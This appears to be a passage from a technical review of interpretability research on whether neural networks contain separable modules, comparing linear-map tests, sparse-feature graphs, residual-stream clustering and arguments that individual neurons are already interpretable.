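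They tested the blocks by looking up each input's nearest neighbours. In the table, an image score of 1 means the two blocks work equally well for finding a property, and a score of 16 means the intended block yields 16 times as many matches as the other. A language score of 0 means the blocks work equally well, and a score of 1 means only the intended block yields matches. Swin Base is an image transformer, and GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters.

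| Map allowed | Style, Swin Base | Content, Swin Base | Grammar, GPT-2 XL | Meaning, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Reordering's failure in these two models is unsurprising, because transformers pass information along a residual stream whose coordinates are arbitrary. VGG-16 is more informative because it uses rectifiers. Its style score was 2.1 with reordering and 11.1 with a linear map, and its content score was 0.9 with reordering and 3.8 with a linear map. The ResNets were an exception, scoring below 1.3 even with linear maps.

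These tests don't include ablation, so they are much weaker evidence of modules than the results for recurrent networks. They show that one can read style and content from different subspaces. The directions for motion and colour were also easy to read, yet removing them had little effect. The meaning scores may also partly reflect shared vocabulary, since paraphrases often use the same words.

### Whether the map creates the separation

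A linear map can exaggerate tiny differences. Its condition number is the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any direction, and in some of the image experiments this reached about 10,000. Such a map can turn two directions only a hundredth of a degree apart into separate axes. Saha and colleagues therefore ran several controls:

- For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, they made 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching. The average score was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps.
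- When they shuffled the correct answers before learning the maps, the average score was 0.010.
- When two of the 11 cognitive tasks shared much of their computation, no linear map scored above 0.052. The best scores for the unrelated pair were 0.70 with softplus and 0.47 with tanh.
- They tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, which is impossible in principle because the content determines the category. The method failed, as it should.

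The first two controls are easy to pass because a random block of a few dimensions contains little of either signal, and no map can learn to predict answers unrelated to the network's activity. The overlapping tasks are a better test because the answers were real and the search was equally flexible. They are good evidence that the method doesn't separate just any two functions.

None of these controls uses an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the separation comes from training. This is a particular concern for images, because colour and texture are already in the pixels and an untrained network may preserve them. It matters less for the recurrent networks, where ablation shows that the trained network relies on different blocks for different tasks.

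The method is also narrower in scope than clustering. Like the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues, it requires the researcher to name the functions first. Saha and colleagues also leave splits into more than two functions to later work, and a network could split cleanly for each of many pairs of functions without having a single division that works for all of them.

### Graphs of sparse features

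A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that finds directions in a layer's activations without labels. It learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of these directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic (2023) argued for this approach because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

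Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. A network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping directions, so many neurons take part in more than one. In a graph of neurons, these mixed neurons would link unrelated functions and blur the clusters. A graph of features might keep those functions separate.

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin built feature graphs for two Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and one billion parameters. The features came from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Each layer had its own graph, with 16,384 features as nodes and edges between features that were active together over a million tokens of educational web text.

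Both models' graphs had modular communities, short paths between features and a few highly connected hubs, with values similar to those measured in the brain's cortex. The hubs and communities had recognisable themes, such as grammar and meaning. The graphs also resembled a fractal at scales smaller than a typical Leiden community. Its dimension was about 1.35, meaning that doubling the size of the boxes used to cover a graph cuts the number needed by a factor of about 2.5.

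The resemblance to cortex is weak evidence of separable subsystems, because many other networks, including social ones, also have short paths, clusters and hubs. The graph can also depend on how training divides concepts into features. If two concepts always occur together, training for sparsity favours one feature that covers both, which removes what would have been the strongest edge. If training splits one concept into several similar features, they can form a cluster much as copied neurons do. Repeating the analysis on a Gemma model with random weights would help distinguish structure the model learned from structure that comes from the text or the transcoders.

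Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped sparse-autoencoder features that were active together on a handful of prompts, then tested the groups by intervening on them. Some groups corresponded to concepts, such as a country, and others to relations, such as "capital city" or the language of a translation.

Ablating a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one produced answers to a different question. For example, if the prompt asks for the capital of France, amplifying the group for China should lead the model to answer "Beijing". Deng and colleagues could also change both parts of the question at once by combining a concept group with a relation group. Most concept groups appeared from the first layer, while the more abstract relation groups were concentrated in later layers.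 The groups captured concepts and relations more completely than single features did, while remaining specific to those concepts and relations.

This is better evidence of function than a community score, and the combinations suggest that the model handles concepts and relations at least partly separately. But the groups come from prompts about the concepts they represent, so they don't show how the rest of the model divides. Amplification is also harder to interpret than ablation. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also trained pairs of directions that each produced one task alone but produced an unrelated task together. Ordinary features may not have these effects, since Hewitt trained his directions to have them, but a successful amplification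 doesn't establish that a group has one fixed function.

### Communities in the residual stream

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) clustered the coordinates of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. OLMo's developers published checkpoints from its training, including the random starting weights, so the researchers could compare the trained model with its untrained version.

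They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through each model and recorded the residual stream at the last token, before each attention block and each MLP. Each of the stream's 4,096 coordinates (2,560 in Gemma) is a node in the graph, and its 20 strongest correlations, positive or negative, are its edges. They then clustered the graphs with a version of Leiden that favours positive edges inside communities and negative edges between them.

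They found between 6 and 87 communities per layer at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. To check whether the communities mattered, they used each layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. They replaced the coordinates with community averages and measured how much of the Jacobian these averages captured. In all 32 layers of the untrained OLMo, the communities captured more than random groups of the same sizes did. The median difference was 19.2 standard deviations, the largest for any model or checkpoint.

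Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that this match between communities and Jacobians is partly built into the architecture. The skip connection may explain much of it, because an untrained layer passes the residual stream on almost unchanged. Communities that persist from one layer to the next will therefore describe the layer's Jacobian well, while random groups will do much worse if they are drawn separately for the layer's input and output.

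Training did change how much coordinates with edges to many communities affected the layer's output. The researchers tested this by comparing the 10% of coordinates whose edges were most spread out across communities with the 10% whose edges were most concentrated.

| OLMo checkpoint | Layers where spread-out coordinates had more effect | Median difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0 of 32 | 0.01 |
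| 471,000 steps | 14 of 32 | 0.12 |
| 1.41 million steps | 24 of 32 | 0.25 |

The other models gave mixed results. The effect appeared in 16 of Llama's 32 layers but only 4 of Gemma's 42, and 13 of Gemma's layers showed the opposite. The count also depends heavily on the clustering algorithm. The final OLMo model showed the effect in 24 layers with the original algorithm, but in only 4 to 12 with three alternatives. With random weights, no OLMo layer showed it under any of the algorithms.

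A more basic problem is that the communities depend on the coordinates that training happened to use. One could rotate the stream so that its coordinates became its principal components, which are uncorrelated over the sample by definition. The model would give exactly the same outputs, but the correlation graph would have no communities. It is therefore hard to treat the communities as the model's subsystems. The comparison with random weights is still the study's most useful lesson for graphs of this kind, because without it the communities could easily have been mistaken for something the model had learned.

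### The case for neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons had never needed replacing as the unit of analysis. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

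Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to the way neurons grow during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata blames the architecture for the mixed neurons in the last layer of Inception v1. In a version with standard design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

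Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, relays two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how billions of connections produce an answer.

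Other work supports the argument more firmly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse-autoencoder features do, which removes one reason to prefer features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that activates only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

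The Qwen model's sparsity may not be typical. When inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% increase in error in 23 models, even the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons on each token, compared with 7.8% for the Qwen model.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic based on its inputs, but in both cases it makes "John" a more likely answer. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

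Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

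### What the dispute means for clustering neurons

The results of Saha and colleagues weaken negative findings from neuron graphs. If the neurons don't form clusters, or if ablating clusters reveals no specialisation, the modules may still exist in rotated or overlapping directions. In the MLPs of language models, however, the evidence for clean neurons suggests that most neurons have one main function, which makes mixed neurons a less likely explanation for a failure to find clusters.

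The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they often study different parts of networks. Saha and colleagues' clearest failures at the unit level come from tanh networks and transformer representations, while Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap study MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this division. She argues that the residual stream needs to compress information much more than the MLPs do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, it is reasonable to cluster MLP neurons but not the residual stream's coordinates.

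However, clean neurons don't imply modules. Every neuron could have one clear function and still exchange signals with neurons all over the network, and the graph would then have meaningful nodes but no clusters. The converse also fails, because the rotated six-neuron network has two perfectly separate computations but no clean hidden neuron.

The "John" neuron also illustrates why the choice of edges could matter. A graph based on which neurons are active together could link this neuron to neurons for computer security and to neurons for the Bible, and an algorithm that gives each neuron one community would have to cut one of these links. A graph based on what neurons write could instead group it with others that promote the same name. This may partly explain why, in Shilov and colleagues' tests on Llama, scores based on a neuron's effect on the output yielded more working communities than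 scores based on its activation.
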